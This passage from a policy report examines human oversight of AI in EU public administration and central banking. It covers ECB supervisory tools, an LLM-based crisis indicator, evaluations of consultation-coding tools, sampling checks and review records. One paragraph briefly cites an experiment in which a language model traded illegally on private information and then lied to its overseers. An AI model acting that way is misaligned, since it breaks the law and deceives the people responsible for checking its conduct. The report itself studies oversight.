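An individual deployer can write its own code of conduct, so the housing ministry would not have to wait for an industry body. It could require that officials be able to see the sources behind every AI summary, disregard the output, and record when they disregard it. It could also give one unit the power to suspend a forecasting model. The ministry could choose the parts of Article 14 that suit a summary or forecast and apply them to analysis that the Act leaves out.

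No authority can fine the ministry under the AI Act for breaking its own code, but the code might still have some legal effect. EU courts have held that an institution that publishes rules on how it will use its discretion cannot depart from them in an individual case without giving good reasons. If an EU agency promised human checks on grant applications and then skipped them for one company, the company could rely on those rulings. They would be much less useful for challenging an internal policy brief.

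### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024, and the EU signed it on the first day.

The convention covers any use of AI by public authorities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, rather than a closed list of uses like Annex III. It has an exemption for national security. States must have measures for transparency, oversight and accountability, and must assess and manage risks. The Commission's draft places the disease model used to quarantine a whole flight outside Annex III, but the convention could cover it because it affects people's liberty. The convention probably would not cover a routine growth forecast.

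The convention would add little to an official's daily duties. It binds states and the EU but lets them choose how to comply, and the EU plans to implement it mainly through the AI Act. It also creates no court where a person could complain. It could be more useful as an argument for extending the law, because a government would have to explain how it manages serious risks from systems outside Annex III.

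The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not entered into force by late 2025. Before relying on the convention, a public body should check the Council of Europe's treaty register to see whether it is in force and whether the body's own state, or the EU, has ratified it.

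## How do the rules apply to financial stability assessments?

Most financial stability assessments fall outside the AI Act's oversight rule. In these assessments, public authorities judge risks to the financial system as a whole, for example whether banks could absorb a sharp fall in house prices. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not include this work, so central banks and supervisors largely decide for themselves how their staff should check AI output. A few of their tools are closer to the listed uses because they help assess particular people.

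### How the European Central Bank uses AI

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks, monitors risks to the financial system and sets interest rates. Its staff have used AI for all three tasks. Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026) reports that a machine-learning model has helped staff prepare interest-rate decisions since the end of 2022. The model uses about 60 indicators, including inflation expectations and cost pressures, and staff update it several times a quarter.

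Most of the ECB's named tools are used in banking supervision. Pedro Machado, an ECB representative on the bank's Supervisory Board, described six of them in the speech *Artificial intelligence and supervision* (2025). He said that most of the ECB's uses do not fall into the AI Act's highest risk categories, but he did not classify each tool. The last column below is therefore this report's reading of the Act, not the ECB's position.

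| Tool | What it does | Likely position under Annex III |
|---|---|---|
| Agora | Brings supervisory data together in one place | Outside |
| Athena | Searches and summarises millions of pages, with visible sources | Outside |
| Delphi | Combines market indicators and social media information to spot risks to banks | Outside |
| Medusa | Finds documents about supervisory findings and measures | Outside |
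| Navi | Maps ownership and funding links between companies | Outside |
| Heimdall | Reads questionnaires about the suitability of bank directors | Unsettled |

Athena now uses large language models, according to the ECB's annual report on supervision in 2025. Supervisors also use Navi to study how trouble could spread between institutions, which is one purpose of a stress test.

For financial stability, the most ambitious tool is an early-warning indicator called SPOT. It comes from Kellner, Lang and colleagues, in *A SPOT in the dark*, a staff working paper that does not represent the ECB's views. Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026), in *From dictionaries to AI*, explain how it works. The researchers gave a language model about 1.1 million *Financial Times* articles published since 2005 and used three prompts:

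1. Keep only the articles that are mainly about economics or finance.
2. Decide whether each of these signals an event that could severely harm the euro area's economy or financial stability within a year.
3. For each article that does, rate the event's probability and severity from 0 to 3, and identify its likely timing and source.

The indicator is the average of probability times severity across the articles that passed the first step. Suppose 100 articles pass, and 10 of them signal an event with a probability of 2 and a severity of 3. Those 10 score 6 each and the other 90 score 0, so the indicator is 0.6.

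SPOT peaked around the start of the 2008 financial crisis, the euro area debt crisis, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. It also improved estimates of how weak growth could be a year ahead more than established measures of geopolitical risk, policy uncertainty and financial stress did. But four episodes is a small sample, and the language model's training data includes text written after most of them. The model may associate a 2007 article about mortgages with a crisis because later texts link the two. Fell and colleagues say that the wording of their prompts only partly reduces this problem, so SPOT's performance in the next crisis will be much better evidence of how well it works than its record in past ones.

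They also used AI to measure the tone of 43 issues of the ECB's own *Financial Stability Review*. They suggest comparing each draft chapter with the risk rankings that staff have already agreed, and flagging any chapter that has become more alarming or more relaxed when the analysis has not changed. An editor would then decide whether the difference is in substance or only in style. Using AI to check staff drafts is lower-risk than using it to write them, but an institution that sends confidential drafts to an outside model still needs rules on access and data retention.

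According to the ECB, its general AI principles are non-binding guidance on responsible design and use, developed by a task force on ethics and AI for the euro area's central banks and banking supervisors. Machado described some firmer internal rules, which require an operational risk assessment for every AI use, even a prototype, and require human judgement to remain central to any important output that affects a bank.

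### Why most of these uses are outside the high-risk list

The European Commission's draft classification guidelines exclude systems that assess only companies from Annex III's entry on credit scoring. Some national central banks rate companies to decide whose loans they will accept as collateral. An AI tool that produces these ratings from balance sheets and financial statements would not be high-risk. The same applies when the lender also assesses an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

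The Commission excludes a credit score for the owner of a business that is not a separate legal entity, as long as the system uses only business data. This is hard to reconcile with its general position that sole traders are natural persons. A sole trader who loses business credit may also lose their household's income.

Many banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need against possible losses, which EU law calls the internal ratings-based approach. A bank might use AI to estimate losses on 50,000 mortgages, for example. If it uses the system solely to calculate capital, the system is outside the entry, even though the borrowers are natural persons. If the bank also intends the system to decide who gets a mortgage, the system is high-risk, even if that is not its main purpose.

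A bank can keep its capital model out of the high-risk category by running it separately from its credit-scoring system. The European Commission accepts this even if the scoring system uses the capital model's output as an input. Only the scoring system is then high-risk. Whether the two systems are really separate is assessed case by case, based on their components, functions and links to each other.

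The same logic should protect most supervisory analysis. Suppose a central bank uses AI to estimate how many of two million mortgages would default if unemployment rose by three percentage points. The model processes data about households, but nobody uses the result to decide whether a particular household gets credit. It would be different if a bank used the same model to screen applicants.

Under the draft guidelines, AI used for anti-money-laundering work falls outside the credit-scoring entry unless it is functionally linked to a creditworthiness assessment and also intended for that use. Recital 59 of the AI Act also excludes the administrative work of financial intelligence units, which analyse reports of suspicious transactions, from the law enforcement entries. A recital helps to interpret a law but cannot override its articles. This one covers only administrative tasks, so a police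 force that uses AI to profile a suspect in a money-laundering investigation cannot rely on it.

### A tool that reads bank directors' questionnaires

Heimdall is the ECB's hardest case because it is used to assess people. Before someone can serve on the board of a large bank, the ECB checks whether they are "fit and proper", meaning they have the reputation, experience and time the job requires. These checks accounted for about 1,240 (48.8%) of the ECB's 2,549 supervisory decisions in 2025. Machado said that Heimdall reads the questionnaires, translates them where necessary and highlights relevant passages, but "does not decide".

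That alone does not keep Heimdall off the high-risk list. The closest entry in Annex III covers AI for "the recruitment or selection of natural persons", including the evaluation of candidates. One could argue that the ECB takes part in selecting directors, since a bank cannot keep a director whom the ECB has rejected. Losing such a post also affects a person's career much as a failed job application does.

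The counterargument is that the bank selects the candidate and the ECB only checks that the choice meets legal standards. Annex III has no general entry for official approval of people in regulated professions. Reading "recruitment or selection" to cover only the bank's choice seems more natural, but the Act does not expressly exclude a regulator that can veto an appointment.

If Heimdall is within the entry, the next question is whether the filter applies. Translation would probably qualify, since the European Commission exempts AI that translates applications for public assistance. Highlighting is less certain. A tool might only help a supervisor find the answer about a candidate's other board seats, but if it marks an answer as a sign of poor reputation, it is evaluating the candidate, which would probably count as profiling and rule out the filter.

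Heimdall's status is therefore unsettled. ECB slides from 2023 already list a tool for machine reading of thousands of these applications. So if Heimdall is high-risk, the grace period for older public-sector systems would probably give the ECB until August 2030 to comply, unless the tool's design changes significantly before then. The ECB would benefit from recording now what the tool highlights and why, because the European Data Protection Supervisor may later ask for this information.

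### What authorities ask of banks and of themselves

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has published the most detailed guidance on overseeing AI in finance, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). This consultation draft is not binding and is addressed to banks, insurers and other financial institutions, not to central banks. A central bank could still adopt most of it, since an economist reading a model's output has much the same problem as a bank's risk manager.

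The table compares this draft and Machado's remarks about the ECB's own tools with the five abilities that Article 14 requires a high-risk system to give its overseers.

| Article 14 | Financial Stability Board, for financial institutions | Machado, on the ECB |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Staff know its capabilities and limits; people who did not build it monitor it | A risk assessment for every use |
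| Stay aware of automation bias | Performance measures reward careful review | Training and a culture of mutual challenge |
| Interpret the output | Explainable models where feasible; confidence scores | Sources one click away; the tool's reasoning available |
| Disregard or override the output | Authority and incentive to intervene; a record of overrides | Human judgement on important outputs |
| Stop the system | A "kill switch" or a gradual return to human operation | Not mentioned |

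The Financial Stability Board asks for more on automation bias than the awareness that Article 14 requires. It wants institutions to give reviewers a reason to be thorough and then to check whether their oversight works, for instance by investigating staff who approve every recommendation from an AI agent without changing it. A central bank could do this easily. If its economists accepted the last 300 AI summaries without a correction, their manager could recheck 20 of them against the original documents.

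The Board lists human approval of every output as one option, suited to cases in which accuracy matters more than speed. People can instead step in only when the system's confidence is low, or set the limits within which it acts. This is similar to Article 14's requirement that oversight be proportionate, but under this guidance the institution chooses the arrangement and no regulator enforces its choice.

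*How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (Adrian, 2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's advice to central banks. Tobias Adrian recommends that AI support supervisors' judgement without replacing it, and warns that relying too much on automated output can create blind spots in periods of stress. His calls for explainability and human oversight match the abilities described in Article 14 to understand a system, interpret its output and resist automation bias. He leaves the controls for overriding or stopping a tool to each authority's governance. He notes that experts who can assess these systems are scarce, especially in emerging markets, and suggests drawing on specialised outside institutions.

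The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, has published guidance on how its members should govern AI. According to Altiorem's summary, *Governance of AI adoption in central banks*, the guidance calls for human review of generative AI, strict validation, staff training and labels on AI output. It also recommends an inventory of tools that includes "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without approval. Human review and validation overlap with Article 14's abilities to interpret, reject and monitor output. Human review also depends on labels and inventories, which are not among Article 14's five abilities, because a head of division can apply extra scepticism to a paragraph on commercial property only if they know that a chatbot wrote it.

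Authorities have found gaps in how banks follow such advice. Starling Insights reports that more than 85% of large European banks use AI, and that Machado has criticised weaknesses in their accountability, senior management oversight and independent challenge. Some banks have given staff the power to veto AI uses, but the ECB noted that nobody had yet measured how well the banks' new arrangements worked.

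The same could be said of the ECB's own safeguards. Machado named the risk of deskilling, in which staff routinely accept AI output and eventually lose the ability to challenge it, but he gave no figures on how often supervisors reject an output. Carlos Bowles's *AI at the ECB and the need to strengthen internal critical thinking* describes a survey in which 1,600 ECB employees estimated that AI could save them 15% of their time. Bowles wants the ECB to protect its staff's capacity to think. The tools' effect on that capacity will depend partly on whether managers leave some of the saved time for checking or fill it all with new tasks.

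### An alarm that is right one time in seven

Suppose a central bank has a model that looks for signs of a coming banking crisis. It raises an alarm in 80% of pre-crisis quarters, meaning those shortly before a crisis, and in 20% of all other quarters. Only 4% of quarters are pre-crisis. In 1,000 quarters of data from many countries, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
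| Pre-crisis quarters | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Other quarters | 192 | 768 | 960 |
| Total | 224 | 776 | 1,000 |

The model raises 224 alarms, of which 32, or about 14%, are right. False alarms outnumber true ones because ordinary quarters are so much more common than pre-crisis ones. Many people would guess that 80% of the alarms are right, because they confuse this share with the share of pre-crisis quarters that the model catches.

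The alarm is still useful. It raises the probability of a coming crisis from 4% to 14%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 1%. An analyst who receives an alarm should first rule out a mundane cause, such as a change in how banks report their loans, and then find out which indicators triggered it. The analyst's note to colleagues should give both the 14% probability and the usual 4%. Writing only that the model "predicts a crisis" would mislead them, and so would dismissing the alarm because most alarms are false.

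The reviewer should be someone who did not build the model, as the Financial Stability Board recommends for monitoring, and should form a view from other evidence before seeing the alarm. The alarm is four times as likely in a pre-crisis quarter as in an ordinary one, so on its own it raises the probability of a crisis from 4% to about 14%. If the reviewer is as accurate as the model, makes unrelated mistakes and also sees a crisis coming, the probability rises to 40%. If the same reviewer sees no crisis coming, it falls back to 4%. But a reviewer who reads the alarm first and then agrees with it adds almost no information, so the probability stays near 14%.

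The policy committee should decide what a 14% risk justifies. At these odds, a measure that costs the economy €1 billion whether or not a crisis comes is worth taking if it would save more than about €7 billion in a crisis. Asking banks to build up slightly more capital might pass this test even when a sudden freeze on mortgage lending would not. The committee should record its reasons, including when it decides to do nothing, so that a later reader can tell whether it accepted the risk deliberately or ignored the warning.

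The committee should also choose how sensitive the model is, rather than leave this to a programmer alone, because the choice depends on how the committee weighs missed crises against false alarms. With a stricter threshold, the model would raise far fewer false alarms but might catch only 50% of pre-crisis quarters. If it raised false alarms in 5% of the other quarters, it would raise 68 alarms in 1,000 quarters, and 20 of them, or 29%, would be right.

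A committee from the wider system of EU central banks already helps prepare the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* and advises the ECB's decision-makers. Its members could ask for these probabilities whenever a draft relies on a model. If it publishes text that an AI wrote, the labelling duty for published text applies to the ECB as it would to a ministry.

The 80% catch rate may also be unreliable. Data on 20 countries over 25 years contain 2,000 quarters, of which 80 would be pre-crisis. If each crisis has eight warning quarters, the rate is based on only ten crises, and several of those might be the same global crisis in different countries. If the next crisis looks different and the model catches only 40% of its warning quarters, an alarm would be right about one time in 13. Nobody would know until afterwards that the model had become less reliable.

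### Can people oversee AI in a financial crisis?

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, economists at the London School of Economics' Systemic Risk Centre (Uthemann also works at the Bank of Canada), make this weakness central to a broader argument in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025). They expect AI to help authorities process information, but argue that it cannot detect the most serious threats to the financial system and that keeping a person "in the loop" will not make AI safe.

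Danielsson and Uthemann see no built-in advantage for AI over human supervisors in predicting crises. They argue that every serious crisis differs from earlier ones, partly because authorities learn from each crisis and act to prevent a repeat. The next one therefore tends to begin where supervisors are not looking. AI learns from past data, and the data that would reveal a new weakness may not exist until it is too late. Before 2008, nobody collected some of the necessary data, and the law prevented authorities from combining much of the rest. Past data also cannot show how future politicians, bank executives and central bank governors will behave under stress.

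A related problem is deciding what the AI should aim for. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment in which researchers told a language model to maximise profits and comply with securities law. The model traded illegally on private information it received, then lied to its overseers. The goals of financial stability conflict more subtly, since a rule that prevents crises may also reduce lending to sound businesses. Machado accepts that supervision has no "well-defined target function to be optimised", and he sees this as a reason to keep humans in charge.

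AI may also end up doing important work without anyone deciding that it should. An institution first uses it for simple tasks. When it does these well, staff come to trust it and give it harder ones, until they give it a task it cannot do. Danielsson and Uthemann compare this with the Peter principle, the idea that organisations promote people until they reach a job they are bad at. The most important decisions come in a crisis, so people may rely on the AI most then, even though it is least reliable because its training data are least relevant.

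Their strongest objection to human oversight is speed. When a shock hits, each bank must decide whether to hold its assets or sell before the others do. AI can make that decision very quickly, and many banks may use similar systems trained on similar data. If the systems all hold, they absorb the shock, but if they all sell, a crisis that once took days or weeks could unfold in minutes or hours. Central banks might not anticipate this, because AI would make markets calmer in ordinary times while making rare crises more severe.

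A committee cannot review a decision that is over before its members can meet. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that human control could also make a crisis more likely, because selling early becomes the better strategy if banks' AI systems predict a slow response from the central bank. The two therefore propose emergency lending that starts automatically when market indicators pass a set threshold, with collateral rules agreed in advance, and possibly an AI that decides how the central bank intervenes.

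The authorities agree with part of this diagnosis. Adrian expects that future flash crashes may come from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. He recommends that central banks monitor AI-driven trading more closely and include its speed in their stress tests. A central bank could learn from this how little time it would have to respond, but someone would still have to act within that time.

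The strength of the objection depends on the task. It hardly affects a twice-yearly report, a stress test or a check on a bank director, because staff have weeks to examine the output. Danielsson and Uthemann also use competition to explain why firms will remove people from their processes, but a central bank has no competitor that will overtake it if it spends another day on a review. The greater danger in this slower work is that staff will gradually come to trust the output more. Promises to keep human judgement central do little to prevent this unless somebody measures whether staff still find and correct mistakes.

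Their case for automatic action is stronger in a fast market panic, but their first argument also counts against it. If every crisis is different, a threshold based on past crises may fail to trigger in the next one, or may trigger when there is no crisis. An AI that chose the response would have the same shortage of relevant data. They suggest that central banks will probably need both the threshold and the AI, which would give a bank two chances to respond but would not fix the shortage of data.

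Automatic lending could still involve human judgement. Officials could spend months choosing the threshold, the collateral and the maximum amount, then test them against past and hypothetical crises. The Financial Stability Board calls this kind of control "human-in-command", because people set the limits in advance and do not approve each action. A facility that opens whenever one market rate passes a fixed level might not count as AI under the Act, since it would only apply a rule written by people. It would still need something like Article 14's stop button, and a named official authorised to press it if faulty data triggers billions of euros in loans overnight.

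## How can officials check AI-assisted policy analysis?

Officials can check AI-assisted policy analysis by splitting it into tasks and comparing each result with something the AI did not produce, such as the original study, a citizen's letter or a second calculation. Reading the finished brief carefully is not enough, because many errors cannot be detected from the brief alone.

Suppose the housing ministry expands its brief on rent control. An official uses AI to find and summarise research, sort 20,000 replies to a public consultation, estimate how a rent cap would affect house building, and draft options for the minister.

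### Where errors enter

| Task | How an error can enter | Could a reader of the brief see it? | Check that would find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding evidence | The tool invents a study or misses an important one | An invented study, by looking it up; a missing one, only by already knowing of it | Open every cited source and run a separate search in a research database |
| Summarising | The summary drops a condition, such as "only in older buildings" | No | Compare the summary with the original |
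| Coding replies (assigning them to themes) | The tool picks the wrong theme, or the list lacks the right one | No, because the brief gives only totals | Have people code a sample without seeing the tool's answers |
| Modelling effects | The code uses monthly rents where it needs annual ones | Only if the result looks implausible | Calculate one case by hand and change one assumption at a time |
| Drafting advice | "May reduce" becomes "will reduce", or an option disappears | A contradiction, sometimes; a missing option, rarely | Trace each claim to its source and compare the draft with a list of options written beforehand |

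Omissions are harder to find than false statements. The Commission's guidelines for researchers now emphasise verifying cited sources, factual claims and the content of summaries, according to Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines*. Those checks would expose an invented study, but officials would need a separate search to find studies the tool had missed.

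Errors also carry over from one task to the next. If the search misses the main study on house building, the summaries and the draft can both be accurate and still mislead the minister. A reviewer who compares the draft only with the AI's summaries won't catch the omission, because the two will match.

### What staff rules require

The European Commission's *Guidelines for Staff on the Use of Online Available Generative Artificial Intelligence*, in their 2023 version, apply to officials, other employees, seconded national experts and contractors. They cover chatbots and similar outside tools that anyone can use online, and set five rules:

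1. Never give the tool personal data or information that is not already public.
2. Critically assess every response for bias and factual errors.
3. Critically assess whether the output infringes copyright or other intellectual property rights.
4. Never copy output directly into public documents.
5. Never rely on these tools for critical and time-sensitive processes.

The fourth rule is stricter than the AI Act, which lets a public body publish unchecked AI-generated text if it labels it.

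The Commission has since revised the guidelines. In RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*, a spokesperson says they were last updated in May 2025 and that there is "always human oversight". In *I would like access to Guidelines for staff*, Le Borgne asked for access to a revision dated July 2025. The Commission released a staff guide and others on subjects such as management and procurement.

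The 2023 guidelines do not cover tools that the European Commission builds or controls itself. In 2024 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no standard process for verifying the output of AI tools, that each system's owner decided how to do it, and that it was working on guidelines for these owners. For a planned tool that would analyse public feedback, staff were to check the contributions it selected against the originals before using them.

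The European Ombudsman's non-binding *Closing Note on the Strategic Initiative on how the European Commission decides*, from December 2024, says that staff need training in how to examine AI output and that internal procedures should encourage them, not just allow them, to depart from it. Emily O'Reilly, the Ombudsman at the time, argued that good administration requires EU institutions to ensure accurate results, reasons and effective oversight for every AI system that supports their decisions, whether or not the system is high-risk.

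Her former office, the European Ombudsman, applies a similar principle to itself. Its *Artificial intelligence* page makes staff fully responsible for anything they produce with AI support. The office uses GPT@EC, the Commission's in-house chatbot, but warns that inaccuracies may limit the tool's value for research, and reserves decisions and recommendations for people.

The UK, which is outside the EU, has general AI rules and separate rules on the quality of analysis. The fourth principle in the Government Digital Service's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) is to have "meaningful human control at the right stages". In a short version of the principles, the government says officials must verify AI outputs.

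The UK's rules on analysis are older than today's chatbots but suit them well. The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) revises guidance that followed a review of government modelling. Its *Introduction* addresses everyone who commissions, uses, carries out or assures analysis, and its *Roles and the analytical lifecycle* calls for quality assurance at every stage. Whoever commissions the work must agree with the analyst on the balance between time, resources and quality. Before the official opens the chatbot for the rent control brief, they would have to discuss how much checking the minister's deadline allows.

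The UK Government's *Quality assurance maturity model* helps departments assess how well they follow the Aqua Book. The model applies to all government analysis, including analysis for internal decisions by people who are not analysts. It would therefore cover a confidential chatbot summary for a minister, although the EU's labelling duty would not.

Most of these rules are clearer about who checks than about who signs or what to record. The Commission's 2023 guidelines make the person using the tool responsible for checking, but require neither a second reader nor a record. Under the Commission's more specific plans for a complaint-handling tool, case handlers would check each draft reply against linked sources, correct it and get approval from their superiors. The Commission also said it would document how staff reach decisions when using AI tools in general, and the reasons for any departure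 from established practice.

### How well Consult codes consultation replies

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, an in-house development team, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult generates a list of themes for each question, and the policy team edits and approves the list. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes. Officials can see the totals and open the original responses in a dashboard.

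The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested the Consult tool on a consultation about disability benefits and employment support. In total, 125 reviewers checked 87,738 replies to 17 questions. They saw each reply with the themes the tool had chosen and changed any they disagreed with. For each question, two reviewers independently checked the same 1,000 replies, and a single reviewer checked each of the rest.

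The evaluators measured agreement with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when Consult misses themes or adds wrong ones. If a reviewer chose themes A and C and Consult chose only A, Consult would score 0.67 because it found half the reviewer's themes and added no wrong ones.

| Comparison | Replies | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |
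| Two reviewers | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult is at least as good as a human process. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the reviewers edited Consult's answers instead of starting from a blank list. Suppose two reviewers each leave 73 of every 100 answers unchanged and choose independently which ones to change. Only about 53 answers will stay unchanged in both reviewers' versions. Unless the reviewers often make the same corrections, they will agree with each other less than either agrees with Consult. Almost any tool whose answers reviewers mostly accept could get this result.

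The effect of the reviewers' corrections on the overall picture matters more to a minister. The evaluators compared the ranking of themes before and after the corrections, leaving out themes that appeared in under 5% of replies to a question. Only four of the remaining 140 themes moved more than two places. This is reassuring about the most common arguments, but a rare argument can also be important, for example if only a few respondents have noticed a legal problem.

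Reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so by their judgement Consult missed themes about three times as often as it assigned wrong ones. The median review took 19 seconds. Many replies were short, and reviewers spent more time on long ones, but some reviewers may also have accepted Consult's themes without much thought.

The evaluation also tested for bias. Reviewers corrected 27.0% of replies from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6% of replies from people who did not. The evaluation did not test other characteristics, such as age or first language.

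Consult did much worse at first on replies that came through a campaign website. When two reviewers checked them, Consult scored about 0.46 against one and 0.42 against the other, and the reviewers scored only 0.48 against each other. In a second round with single reviewers, Consult scored about 0.86. The evaluation does not explain the increase. It may have come from different reviewers or clearer themes, but officials would want to know the reason before relying on the second figure.

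Results also vary between consultations. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe et al., 2025) tested the tool on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool scored 0.76, and reviewers left 60% of its answers unchanged.

Even perfect coding of the responses would not show a minister what people want. Consult rewords themes to remove agreement or disagreement, according to DSIT's *Consult*, the government's transparency record for the tool. In a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, for example, one theme might be "freedom of choice". The total would show how many people raised the subject, but officials would have to use other answers or read the replies to learn which side those people took.

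### Checking with and without the AI's answer

A second UK tool shows how much the method of checking can matter. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) includes blind tests, in which people coded the replies without seeing the tool's answers. The tool's F1 score in these tests was 0.75 on 9,098 replies. It was 0.93 on 720 replies from live consultations, where researchers corrected the tool's answers instead of coding the replies blind.

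The two tests used different replies, so reviewers' tendency to keep the answer they are shown may explain only part of the gap. But an office that tests a tool only by correcting its answers will probably give it a score that is too high.

In most of the blind comparisons, the tool agreed with people, mainly paid crowd workers, about as well as they agreed with each other. On one question, two departmental researchers separately coded 50 replies. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that adjusts for chance, was 0.77 between the researchers and 0.60 between the tool and the human coding. Fifty replies are too few to be conclusive, but experienced researchers are a fairer comparison for a ministry than crowd workers.

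Without human help, the tool found only 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified in the blind tests. It cannot assign a reply to a theme that is missing from its list, so the Department for Transport concentrates human effort on the list. Reviewers read a random sample of replies, correct the list and write a comment justifying each theme they keep. These comments also create a record of the review.

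Researchers found that when the tool assigned themes, it sometimes inferred too much from a reply or misjudged its sentiment. The department hoped to use the model's internal probabilities to identify doubtful cases, but the model gave every answer tested a probability close to 1, including wrong ones, so officials could not use the probabilities to decide which replies to check.

### What a clean sample shows

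Suppose the housing ministry's tool writes a short summary of each of the 20,000 replies. A reviewer compares 300 randomly chosen summaries with the originals and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be about 1%, or 200 summaries with errors.

If 1% of the summaries are wrong, each one the reviewer picks has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 300 are right is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. A higher error rate would make an error-free sample even less likely, so a reviewer who finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of this limit. To lower it to 0.1%, the reviewer would need about 3,000 summaries without an error.

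The calculation is correct only if the reviewer notices every error in the sample. A reviewer who notices only 80% of them has in effect checked 240 summaries, so the limit rises to 1.25%, or 250 misread replies.

A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in one group. Suppose 100 of the replies are from tenants who write in a regional dialect, and the tool misreads 60 of them, or 0.3% of all replies. On average, the sample will include one or two replies from this group, and there is about a 40% chance that it will include none of the misread ones. If one does turn up, the reviewer may dismiss it as a single error in 300, although the tool misread most of the group's replies.

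Those 60 errors would hardly change the totals, but they could distort the ministry's only evidence on how a rent cap would affect these tenants. Officials can find such errors by checking a separate sample from each group the tool might misread. Checking ten replies in dialect would almost certainly reveal the problem.

The reviewer must first think of groups to test, for instance by language, reply length or whether the reply came through a campaign. Some groups may also be too small to test. The Department for Transport found no evidence of systematic bias in the three questions it examined, but its data included only 11 people aged 70 or over and seven with no formal qualifications.

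The same arithmetic applies to the list of themes. According to the department's calculator, if a consultation has 5,000 replies and 15 themes, each in at least 5% of replies, reading 120 replies gives about 95% confidence that every theme appears at least once. A sample that size would miss a theme found in only 1% of replies about 30% of the time.

Officials should also be careful with the margins of error that such tools display. The department's tool gives a 95% confidence interval for each theme's share of replies, but the interval accounts only for how the share might vary with a different set of replies, not for replies the tool misread.

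### A review record for a policy brief

Officials can turn Article 14's five abilities into a one-page record of how they checked a brief. The AI Act does not require such a record for the rent control brief, but keeping one is good practice. The entries below are invented.

| Article 14 ability | What to record | Entry for the rent control brief |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Which tool did which task, and its known weaknesses | "Chatbot summarised 12 studies and drafted the options. It sometimes omits conditions." |
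| Stay aware of automation bias | What the reviewer concluded before seeing the output | "I listed four options first. The draft had three and left out rent subsidies." |
| Interpret the output | The source behind each important claim | "Traced all eight claims behind the recommendation to the original studies." |
| Disregard or override the output | What the reviewer changed or rejected, and why | "Changed 'will reduce building' to 'may reduce building'. Two studies disagree." |
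| Stop the system | When to go back to manual work, and who decides | "If a second summary is wrong, the head of unit stops their use and we read all 12 studies." |

The reviewer and the person who approves the brief should both sign and date the record. They should be different people where possible, and the reviewer should not be the official who prompted the chatbot. The approver can then ask about specific entries, such as why two studies disagree, without repeating the whole review.

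The record is useful only if the entries are specific. "Output checked for accuracy" could describe five hours of work or none. An empty override row may mean the draft was good, but a long run of empty rows is a reason to recheck some briefs.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

One objection is that an official who checks everything might as well do the work without AI. O'Reilly partly agreed, writing that overseers cannot be expected to repeat all of an AI system's reasoning, because that would lose any efficiency gains. At three minutes each, comparing all 20,000 summaries with the original replies would take 1,000 hours, while checking a sample of 300 would take 15 hours.

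One way to check a brief is to spend the most time on the claims that its recommendation depends on. Suppose the brief makes 60 factual claims, and the recommendation depends on eight of them. The reviewer could spend 15 minutes on each of those eight and five minutes on each of ten others chosen at random, which takes just under three hours. If any of the ten is wrong, the reviewer checks the remaining 42 as well, which takes another three and a half hours.

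The Department for Transport makes a similar choice. It requires people to review the list of themes, but a formal check of how the tool assigns them to replies is optional. It reasons that exact percentages are a poor measure of public opinion anyway, because people choose whether to answer a consultation. In its internal guidance, it prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to "47% of respondents felt". The department estimates that the tool saves 50–70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation after paying for human review. That estimate depends on accepting some errors in individual replies, which would be much harder to justify if each reply affected someone's benefits.

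An official can confirm that a cited study exists in a minute by opening the link, but confirming that an AI summary has left out nothing important takes about as long as reading the study. If a ministry's recommendation on a rent cap depends on one study, the official should read it, and the summary will save little time. AI summaries can still save time on 40 background studies, where a missed detail is unlikely to change the advice.

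The stakes can also change after the review. If the ministry later uses a background note as evidence for a bill, the light check that suited the note is no longer enough, and someone should go back to the sources. They can use the review record to find the claims nobody has checked.

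## Do human overseers catch a system's errors?

Human overseers catch some of an AI system's errors, but in most experiments they miss many, and they also overturn some correct outputs. They do best when they can check an output against something else, such as a source document or their own knowledge of the case. General training and warnings have not solved the problem in trials, although for automation bias, Article 14 expressly requires only awareness.

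### Hiring and lending with a biased AI

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. It recruited 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers knew how good each choice was. The researchers paid the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

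One group decided alone. A second received recommendations from a "generic" AI that considered gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans. A third used a "fair" AI that ignored both characteristics. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

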